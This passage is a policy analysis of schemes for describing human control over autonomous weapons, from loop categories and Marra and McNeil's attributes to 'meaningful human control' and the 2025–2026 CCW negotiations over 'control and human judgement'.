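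These results are easier to defend than Sharkey's, at least for the gun. But the surroundings can reduce the required human control only to a fixed minimum. The Navy's CAPTOR mine would fail because it attacked without further human involvement, even though no civilian vessels came within its reach. Amoroso and Tamburrini's own reasoning about deserts and open sea suggests that such a mine should at least be considered.

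Their level 4 also requires only that the supervisor can override the weapon, and it omits Sharkey's reference to a limited time. They acknowledge in a note that a defensive gun may have to fire faster than anyone can react, and suggest a special regime for such weapons, perhaps with a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles known projectiles. The colours could help a sailor notice that the gun is firing at the wrong kind of object and halt it, but they would do little to help her veto the first shot.

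### Three attributes of the machine

A level describes how a person and a machine divide one decision, but not how well the machine copes with a crowded harbour or how far it may depart from its orders. The lawyers Marra and McNeil took three attributes from the engineers Troy Jones and Mitch Leammukda to cover more of these factors.

The attributes are how often the machine needs an operator, how well it works in surroundings its designers did not foresee, and how far it may change its plan to complete the mission. Marra and McNeil call the last one assertiveness. In their example, a robot that normally attempts only manoeuvres with at least a 90 per cent chance of success finds a boulder in its path, and its best option is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. An unassertive robot stops and calls for help, while an assertive one lowers its standard and jumps.

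A machine can have a lot of one attribute and little of another. The Tomahawk missiles of the 1991 Gulf War needed almost nothing from their operators after launch, but they could fly only over terrain already mapped in their memory and could not switch targets. Marra and McNeil therefore put them near the automated end of their spectrum.

The ratings below are rough, but they show where the attributes help.

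| Attribute | Ship's gun, second setting | Harpy | Drone with a marked truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for an operator | Low; the sailor may watch a whole attack without acting | None after launch | Constant until the link fails, then none |
| Tolerance of uncertain surroundings | Low; it relies on a fairly empty sky | Low; it can search unfamiliar ground but recognises only radar signals | Moderate; it must follow the truck past smoke and trees |
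| Assertiveness | Low; it fires at whatever meets fixed criteria | Low; it searches, then dives | Low if it breaks off when it loses the truck, much higher if it may choose another |

Assertiveness is the best of the three for the drone because it draws attention to what the software may do when the plan fails. The pilot may not know this, and it determines whether the drone is still attacking the pilot's target.

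The frequency of human interaction sounds most like the loop, but it is a less helpful attribute. Suppose the ship's gun fights off an attack at its second setting and the sailor, seeing nothing wrong, never touches the button. She has intervened exactly as often as she would have at the third setting, with the button disconnected. Marra and McNeil treat a human veto as an intermediate arrangement, but a count of interactions would not show a veto that goes unused.

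Marra and McNeil count greater tolerance of uncertainty as greater autonomy, but it can also make a weapon safer. A gun that can tell an airliner from a missile in crowded airspace is safer than one that cannot. Anyone who combined the three attributes into a single score would rate the safer gun as more autonomous and might regulate it more strictly.

They would rather regulate particular steps of a machine's decision-making than base regulation on such a score. For example, the law could require a drone to observe for longer, or with more kinds of sensor, if its first scan suggested that children might be nearby.

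### Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, kept the loop categories and added two other measures. An essay in War on the Rocks explains that people use "autonomy" for the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine and the type of decision it makes, each of which can vary independently. Scharre presented the same three dimensions to governments at the CCW talks in April 2015. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the command relationship is the familiar difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

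The type of decision is easy to overlook because it seems obvious. A warship may have an automatic bilge pump that starts when water reaches a float, and a sailor can switch it off. She is on the loop for the pump just as she is for the gun, but only the gun is a subject for diplomatic conferences, because of the type of decision it automates.

The three weapons rank differently on different dimensions. The drone probably has the most complex software, since it has to recognise a truck from changing angles, but it automates only the steering. Harpy is much simpler, yet it selects its own targets. A government that worried mainly about sophisticated AI would restrict the drone and leave Harpy unrestricted, even though a person chose the drone's target. The gun also selects its own targets, but only from a class of small, fast objects that seldom have people on board.

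The dimensions therefore explain why arguments about autonomy so often go wrong, with one speaker describing the software and another the decision. Levels of human involvement run from more to less, but types of decision have no natural order, and determining which decisions a machine may make takes judgment beyond Scharre and Horowitz's scheme. The categories of command relationship are also matters of degree, according to Popular Science.

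### Deveraux's rules for the people who launch

In his US Army War College monograph, Deveraux proposes defining people's duties instead of grading the machine. He urges the Pentagon to focus less on what an operator can do after activation and to specify what people must do beforehand. He groups these duties under certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

Certification would require trained specialists to plan and run the missions, and to hold a formal qualification similar to the one for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. Authority means written policy would name the commander who may approve a launch. Deveraux would have a division or a joint task force approve weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release less controversial ones. Restrictions would limit targets and places, partly through the planning checklist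 he proposes. Accountability would require units to report and investigate mistaken attacks, and perhaps record them in a database like the one the American military keeps for aviation accidents.

He tests the scheme by applying these duties to three kinds of mission: attacking critical targets, protecting friendly forces and denying terrain to an enemy. These missions are not new categories to replace "in", "on" and "out".

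Harpy's work belongs to the first kind. Deveraux considers hunting air defence radars the simplest case, and he imagines later weapons that look for command posts by searching for tents with heavy radio emissions. A field hospital or a relief agency's camp might match that description, so the restrictions would matter a great deal. The marked-truck drone fits the same kind of mission, but Deveraux separates weapons that home in on a chosen target from those that hunt for their own. He finds the loop misleading, but he still needs the distinction behind the loop categories.

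The ship's gun is a protective weapon. Deveraux considers such defences widely accepted, but he is franker than most supporters about how little people do after switching one on. He cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare the arrangement to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the human as the body.

Deveraux envisions a future in which a bubble of small drones protects a unit on the ground by ramming enemy drones above it. An operator supervises the drones on a tablet. If the unit comes under attack, the commander can release the operator to join the fighting while the drones carry on alone. The human then moves from on the loop to out of it, just when friendly aircraft may be arriving to help. The loop categories describe that change accurately, but Deveraux adds that somebody with the authority should decide in advance when it may happen.

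His scheme sets out good duties for a military that has already decided to use these weapons, but it is less help in deciding whether to use them. A military could certify the planner, issue a proper order and investigate thoroughly even if the search was too wide from the start.

### Hold, tight and free

Air defence crews work under three standing orders, called weapons control statuses, that set when they may fire. One proposal is to give machines the same orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

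These orders determine whether a battery fires at objects that nobody can identify, which the loop categories do not specify. Suppose that 10 missiles and 40 friendly aircraft approach a battery. The computer identifies nine missiles as hostile and 36 aircraft as friendly, but cannot identify the remaining missile and four aircraft. Under "free", the battery fires at all 10 missiles and at four friendly aircraft. Under "tight", it spares all the aircraft but lets one missile through. Under either order, a sailor or soldier could be on the loop or out of it.

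Commanders know the orders and can change them by area and by hour, so the ship's gun could stay on "tight" while helicopters are flying and switch to "free" once they land. Under "hold", the drone would break off its attack if it lost the marked truck. Harpy could be given an order before launch, but nobody could change it afterwards.

The word "identified" is a problem because a crew may identify an aircraft by its flight path, a radio call and a second radar, while a machine does so when a signal passes a numerical threshold. Unless the order specifies the threshold, "tight" on one weapon could be looser than "free" on another. Self-defence is also a problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, and a machine with the same permission and the same mistaken classification would also have fired under "hold".

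### More prepositions

Other writers have addressed the shortage of categories by adding new ones, named with other prepositions. The British training card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* describes a human "over the loop" as someone who has strategic oversight but little detailed control, and who may be less able to intervene, or have less information for doing so, than a person on the loop. A human "beside the loop" works in partnership with the machine, and one "after the loop" reviews what it did.

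"After" adds information, because whether a military reviews its attacks doesn't depend on what the operator could do at the time. "Over" is mostly a warning that a person on the loop is poorly placed to act, and it would be clearer to state how many seconds the person has and what they can see. "Beside" leaves open who selects the target. "Before the loop" is a reasonable name for setting a weapon's limits in advance, but people do that for every weapon, so the term doesn't distinguish one weapon from another. "Off the loop" has no settled meaning, and "out of the loop" already covers its most natural one.

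The card also uses "in the loop" more strictly than most, only for a person who authorises every stage. By that definition, the drone's pilot is no longer in the loop once the link fails, even though he chose the truck.

### What a rule can use

The richer schemes describe the three weapons better than the loop categories do, but they are harder to turn into law. Amoroso and Tamburrini's conditions can be reduced to nine yes-or-no questions. Is the mission defensive? Did people plan the attack on this target in advance? Are there people in or at the target? Are there civilians nearby, or friendly forces, or enemy autonomous systems? Does the weapon loiter, learn or swarm? Nine such questions have

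2⁹ = 512

possible sets of answers. States would not need 512 rules, because the default covers every case without an agreed exception. They would still have to answer enough of the questions to know whether an exception applied.

Disagreements add up quickly. If two governments agree on each answer with a probability of 95 per cent, and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all nine is

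0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

An exception that depended on only three of the questions would raise the figure to about 86 per cent, which is a good reason to keep each exception short.

Marra and McNeil also fall back on a simpler measure. They criticise talk of humans "in" or "out" of the loop as all-or-nothing and propose three attributes, each of which can vary at four stages of a decision. Yet when they give an example of a rule about shooting, they return to Sheridan's ten-level scale and suggest a limit at level 5, so that no machine could fire without a person's approval. The rule is clear, but it would ban the ship's gun at its second setting whether it was firing over an empty sea or beside an airport, and it would allow an exhausted analyst to approve a target every few seconds.

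Checking compliance is harder still. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to include verification, but inspectors could answer only some of the nine questions by looking at a weapon. They could infer from its fuel and engine whether it can loiter. They would need its software to find out whether it learns, and a later update could change the answer. Inspectors would also need the military's own records of each attack to find out whether civilians were nearby, which mode the weapon was in and how long the operator had to act.

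A military's own reviewers can reasonably work with a dozen measures because they have the software, the test results and the orders. A foreign government may have only a brochure and some wreckage, so it needs a rule that depends on very few facts, preferably ones the other side cannot alter by changing a setting.

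## Human control and judgement as the standard instead

Some writers and diplomats now ask instead whether people have enough influence over an attack, regardless of their position relative to the loop or when they act. The best-known name for this standard is "meaningful human control". Governments that dislike the phrase have proposed alternatives, and in 2026 participants in the UN talks disputed even the order of the words "control" and "judgement".

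### What would make control meaningful

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. British ministers had promised that weapons would stay under human control but had not explained what counted as control, and the group urged them to commit to such control over individual attacks. Without the word "individual", a government could claim to control every strike in a campaign because a minister had approved the campaign.

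Later that year Article 36 set out three requirements. People who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and why a system has suggested a particular target. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible must answer for the outcome.

According to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), the phrase reached diplomats through a paper that Article 36 wrote for a UN expert meeting in 2014. The group argued that law and military practice already assume human control over when, where and how people use weapons, and over the effects. Two years later, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes published a fuller list of requirements for a weapon's design before a war, its use during the war and accountability afterwards. The table sets their list beside three others that DiNapoli compares.

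| Requirement | ICRAC, 2014 | CNAS, 2015 | Roff and Moyes, 2016 | ICRC, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know | The target area, with "full" awareness of the situation | Enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | The outcome sought, the technology and the setting | The weapon, the setting and how they interact |
| Time to think | Enough to deliberate about the target | No separate requirement | Timely judgment and action | No separate requirement |
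| Power to intervene | Rapid suspension or abortion of the attack | No requirement | A potential for timely intervention | Supervision and the ability to intervene |
| The weapon itself | No separate requirement | Designed and tested for effective control | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Predictable, with limits on targets, setting, time and movement |

CNAS's and ICRAC's lists lead to different verdicts on the same weapon. With the ship's gun at its second setting, the sailor may have five seconds to press the stop button when a missile approaches. She and her captain can meet CNAS's requirements if they know what the gun will do and engineers have tested it properly. They fail ICRAC's because nobody can deliberate about the nature of a target in that time. ICRAC also requires more knowledge than any commander has probably ever had.

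Article 36 has called the phrase "meaningful human control" a "placeholder". Starting negotiations with a placeholder was sensible, because governments could agree that some human control was necessary before they agreed how much. But two governments could also endorse the phrase and still allow different weapons.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out what control consists of. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people control an action when the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who brakes for a child but not for a paper bag is responding to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to people and machines working together and arrived at two conditions for control.

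One condition, which they call tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. An investigator would test this by asking whether the system would have held fire if there had been a good reason to do so.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may justly hold her responsible for the results. The usual example is a drunk driver. He cannot control the car when he hits someone, but the accident traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

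A weapon can have a human in the loop and fail both conditions. Suppose a commander wants to destroy only rocket launchers. The software has learned to identify them by a long lorry body with a sloping frame on its back, so it labels a fire engine with a raised ladder as a launcher. An analyst sees the label and a blurred picture and clicks to approve the strike. The fire crew's presence is a decisive reason not to attack, but neither the software nor the analyst responds to it, so the tracking condition is not met.

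Tracing also fails if no one could have put the facts together. The analyst may assume that the engineers tested the software on city traffic, while the engineers may have assumed that analysts would have clear pictures. If the commander cannot learn of either assumption, no one can understand what the arrangement will do.

A sharper picture might be enough to restore tracking without any change to the software. If it lets the analyst reliably reject fire engines, the analyst and the software together will respond to the right facts.

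The conditions can also guide the design and use of weapons that have the human out of the loop. The planners of a CAPTOR minefield could understand what the mines would attack and chose the waters accordingly. But if the war ended while the mines were still armed, they would keep listening for submarines even though there was no longer a reason to sink them. The tracking condition therefore supports adding a timer that disarms the mines, although the timer would not change their loop category.

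Both conditions have weaknesses as a legal standard. A weapon that responded perfectly to a commander's wish to massacre civilians would be under his control in any ordinary sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude this case by counting only a response to relevant moral reasons as control, so people would have to agree on what morality requires before they could agree on whether anyone was in control.

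Tracing may also find someone to blame without protecting anybody. An officer who never opened the manual was still "in a position to understand" the weapon, and it is fair to hold him responsible, but doing so does not help the fire crew.

### Why American officials prefer "judgment"

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats have repeatedly resisted replacing "judgment" with "control". One reason they gave, in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, was that controlling a machine differs from judging whether to use force. An operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment.

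They also argued that less manual control can help a weapon do what its user wants. A missile that homes in on a tank is more likely to hit that tank than one a soldier steers by hand. They defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because no fixed amount of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

The point about reflexive approval is a good one, and Article 36 had made it too. But judgment can be just as meaningless without control, because a commander may correctly judge that an attack should stop but have no way to stop it.

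The argument about manual control is weaker, because few supporters of meaningful human control want soldiers to steer missiles by hand. DiNapoli thinks American officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, and that the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in practice, though disjointedly.

### DiNapoli's case against the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues on four grounds that the Pentagon should stop assessing AI by whether a human is in or on the loop.

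He first objects that a human's place in, on or out of the loop depends on which loop the speaker means, the same problem as in the AMRAAM example. He applies this objection to the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside its fighters. A former Air Force secretary compared the fighter pilot to someone "calling plays", but the pilot's place is unclear if the uncrewed aircraft then works out the details. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

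DiNapoli also objects that the categories set no standard for what the person does. He writes that it does not matter whether the human is awake or asleep at the switch. This overstates the point for a gun that waits for a sailor's approval, because the gun will not fire while the sailor is asleep.

He also objects that the loop draws attention to the operator and away from the people who built the system. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. American transport safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, someone at another station could take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. According to one published account, nobody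 who developed or installed the system faced any known consequences.

The collision is good evidence that investigators should look beyond the operator, but it is a weak argument against the categories. An official can record that a sailor was on the loop and still ask who designed her screen.

Finally, DiNapoli complains that talk of loops puts the machine at the centre and arranges people around it, although war is a human activity. This is more a preference about language than an objection to any particular classification.

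He proposes that control of a system is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". The most valuable part of his proposal is that he would apply this test to all the software used in choosing targets. At an Army demonstration in 2020, for example, a system called TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not cover these three systems because they are not weapon systems.

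DiNapoli does not require that people be able to intervene, partly because many countries already use weapons that would fail such a requirement. Those countries would have to change or give up the weapons to comply, but the fact that they use them does not show that people have meaningful control over them. Bode and Watts would regard DiNapoli's argument as an example of how routine use lowers the standard for human control.

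DiNapoli's definition also leaves open how much understanding is required. A crew that launches Harpy has shaped the outcome by choosing the area, but whether it understands the outcome depends on how much it must know about the radars there.

### The draft of December 2025

Diplomats at the CCW talks worked from a draft that the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It listed measures by which states should ensure this:

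- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself, including through learning during the mission
- timely deactivation, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both
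- a defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets.

A munition that destroys itself after 30 minutes would satisfy the item on deactivation, even if nobody could call it back before then. The draft therefore did not require a human on the loop, and a weapon with the human out of the loop could satisfy every item.

In 2025, the Chair asked whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects anything. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records his questions in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Even Human Rights Watch (2025), a leading supporter of a ban, agreed in reply that absolute human control is not required.

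### A change of word order

By the summer of 2026 the phrase in the draft was "human judgement and control". At the final session, which began on 31 August, the Chair suggested reversing it to "control and human judgement". The unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows why delegates cared about the order.

Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the older phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military may need. Pakistan's delegate objected that without "human" before "control", someone might conclude that a machine could control itself.

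A second dispute, over whether human control could end at activation, mattered more in practice. The Chair's wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects of the attack that it would comply with the law. Norway's delegate took this to mean that a decision before activation would always be enough. The delegate pointed out that attackers have a duty of constant care, which can require them to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway and Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgments while the weapon operates.

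Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive in seconds. Norway answered that people do not need constant control, but they must be able to apply their judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires it.

Pakistan's delegate drew a useful distinction in the debate between care and capacity. A commander who checks a road thoroughly before launching a munition to search it has taken care, but if buses appear ten minutes later, he also needs the capacity to call off the search.

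The ICRC took a position between the two sides. Its delegate said that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On that view, a commander may not need a stop button if he launches the munition into a valley he has sealed off, but might well need one if he launches it onto an open road.

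### What governments agreed

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gave the number of countries as 128. The reversed word order remained when the Chair presented the result the following week. He described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements also specify how people exercise this control and judgement, and list relevant measures.

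Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye's reading does not bind other governments. However, its point about constant control is hardly controversial, since Norway and Pakistan had said the same while arguing for a stronger text.

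The claim that the words add nothing to existing law is much more contentious. Russia's delegate said a week later that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result fell well below Austria's expectations.

The elements then went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Most countries there supported a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference gave the experts two years to "develop" an instrument.

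Anews reported that the experts will also recommend a legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Until states agree otherwise, the elements add no binding obligations to existing law.

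### Are these standards any clearer than the loop?

"Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" leave the amount of control open, so a government can apply any of them to almost any arrangement. The older loop categories are clearer on one narrow point, because they at least specify whether a person must press a key before a gun fires.

Supporters of the newer standards can reply that people can break the adjective into duties and check each one, instead of applying it by itself. The table does this for some of the measures in the December draft.

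| Duty | What an investigator could check | What remains a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the duration and the area | The mission file, the cut-off settings and the flight log | Whether 30 minutes over a town is too long |
| Limit the number of engagements | The settings and the firing log | How many are too many |
| Prevent the weapon from changing its mission | The software and parameters before and after the flight | Which changes are significant |
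| Make timely deactivation possible | Test results and measured delays | What counts as timely |
| Have a human assess the legal obligations | The order, and a record of what the person saw | Whether the person understood it |

An investigator with the military's records could establish most of the middle column. The reply therefore rebuts the charge that the standards mean nothing, but the right-hand column is still vague. In the September debate, the ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time. Two of the measures required only that users be able to do certain things, not that they do them.

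The duties also achieve little if they are optional. The ICRC considers all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. Canada's delegate did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel's described them as practical tools to use where appropriate. Under the Israeli reading, a government could ignore every item in the table and claim that it had ensured control by other means.

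Careful drafting can make a duty easier to check. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that states restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An inspector can check the weapon's target library against that rule. A rule that allowed any military objective would also cover a civilian bus while it was carrying soldiers. By the time of the strike, the bus might be carrying civilians again, and the library would not show the change.

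### The loop in the new wording

Several of the old questions came back as soon as diplomats started to define these duties, including how often a person has to approve a weapon's use. The Chair had proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements. Norway wanted it restored because the limit would make people reauthorise a weapon after a certain number of attacks.

Suppose that a swarm has 20 warheads and its software mistakes farm lorries for missile launchers. It may strike four times before a person has to authorise four more. If r is the chance that the person misses the fault at each review, the expected number of wrong strikes is

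4(1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)

The average stays at about 4.4 if an attentive reviewer misses the fault one time in ten, but rises to about 16.4, not much better than having no limit, if the reviewer misses it nine times in ten. The rule puts a human in the loop for each batch of four strikes, and its value depends on whether that human examines the results or just clicks "yes".

In the argument about capacity, states returned to the question of whether anyone can still stop the weapon. Norway and Ireland asked for something close to a human on the loop, at least where circumstances may change. Singapore replied with the familiar objection that the human would be too slow.

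The definition of an autonomous weapon again raised the question of who selects the target. Before the group adopted the text, the Chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the definition if it attacks a "specific group of targets" that the people behind the attack have determined. It falls inside if they have chosen only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members to attack.

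The Pentagon draws almost exactly the same boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Chair used the same kind of example, a particular formation that people have identified, and his explanation leaves the case of the scattered tanks just as uncertain.
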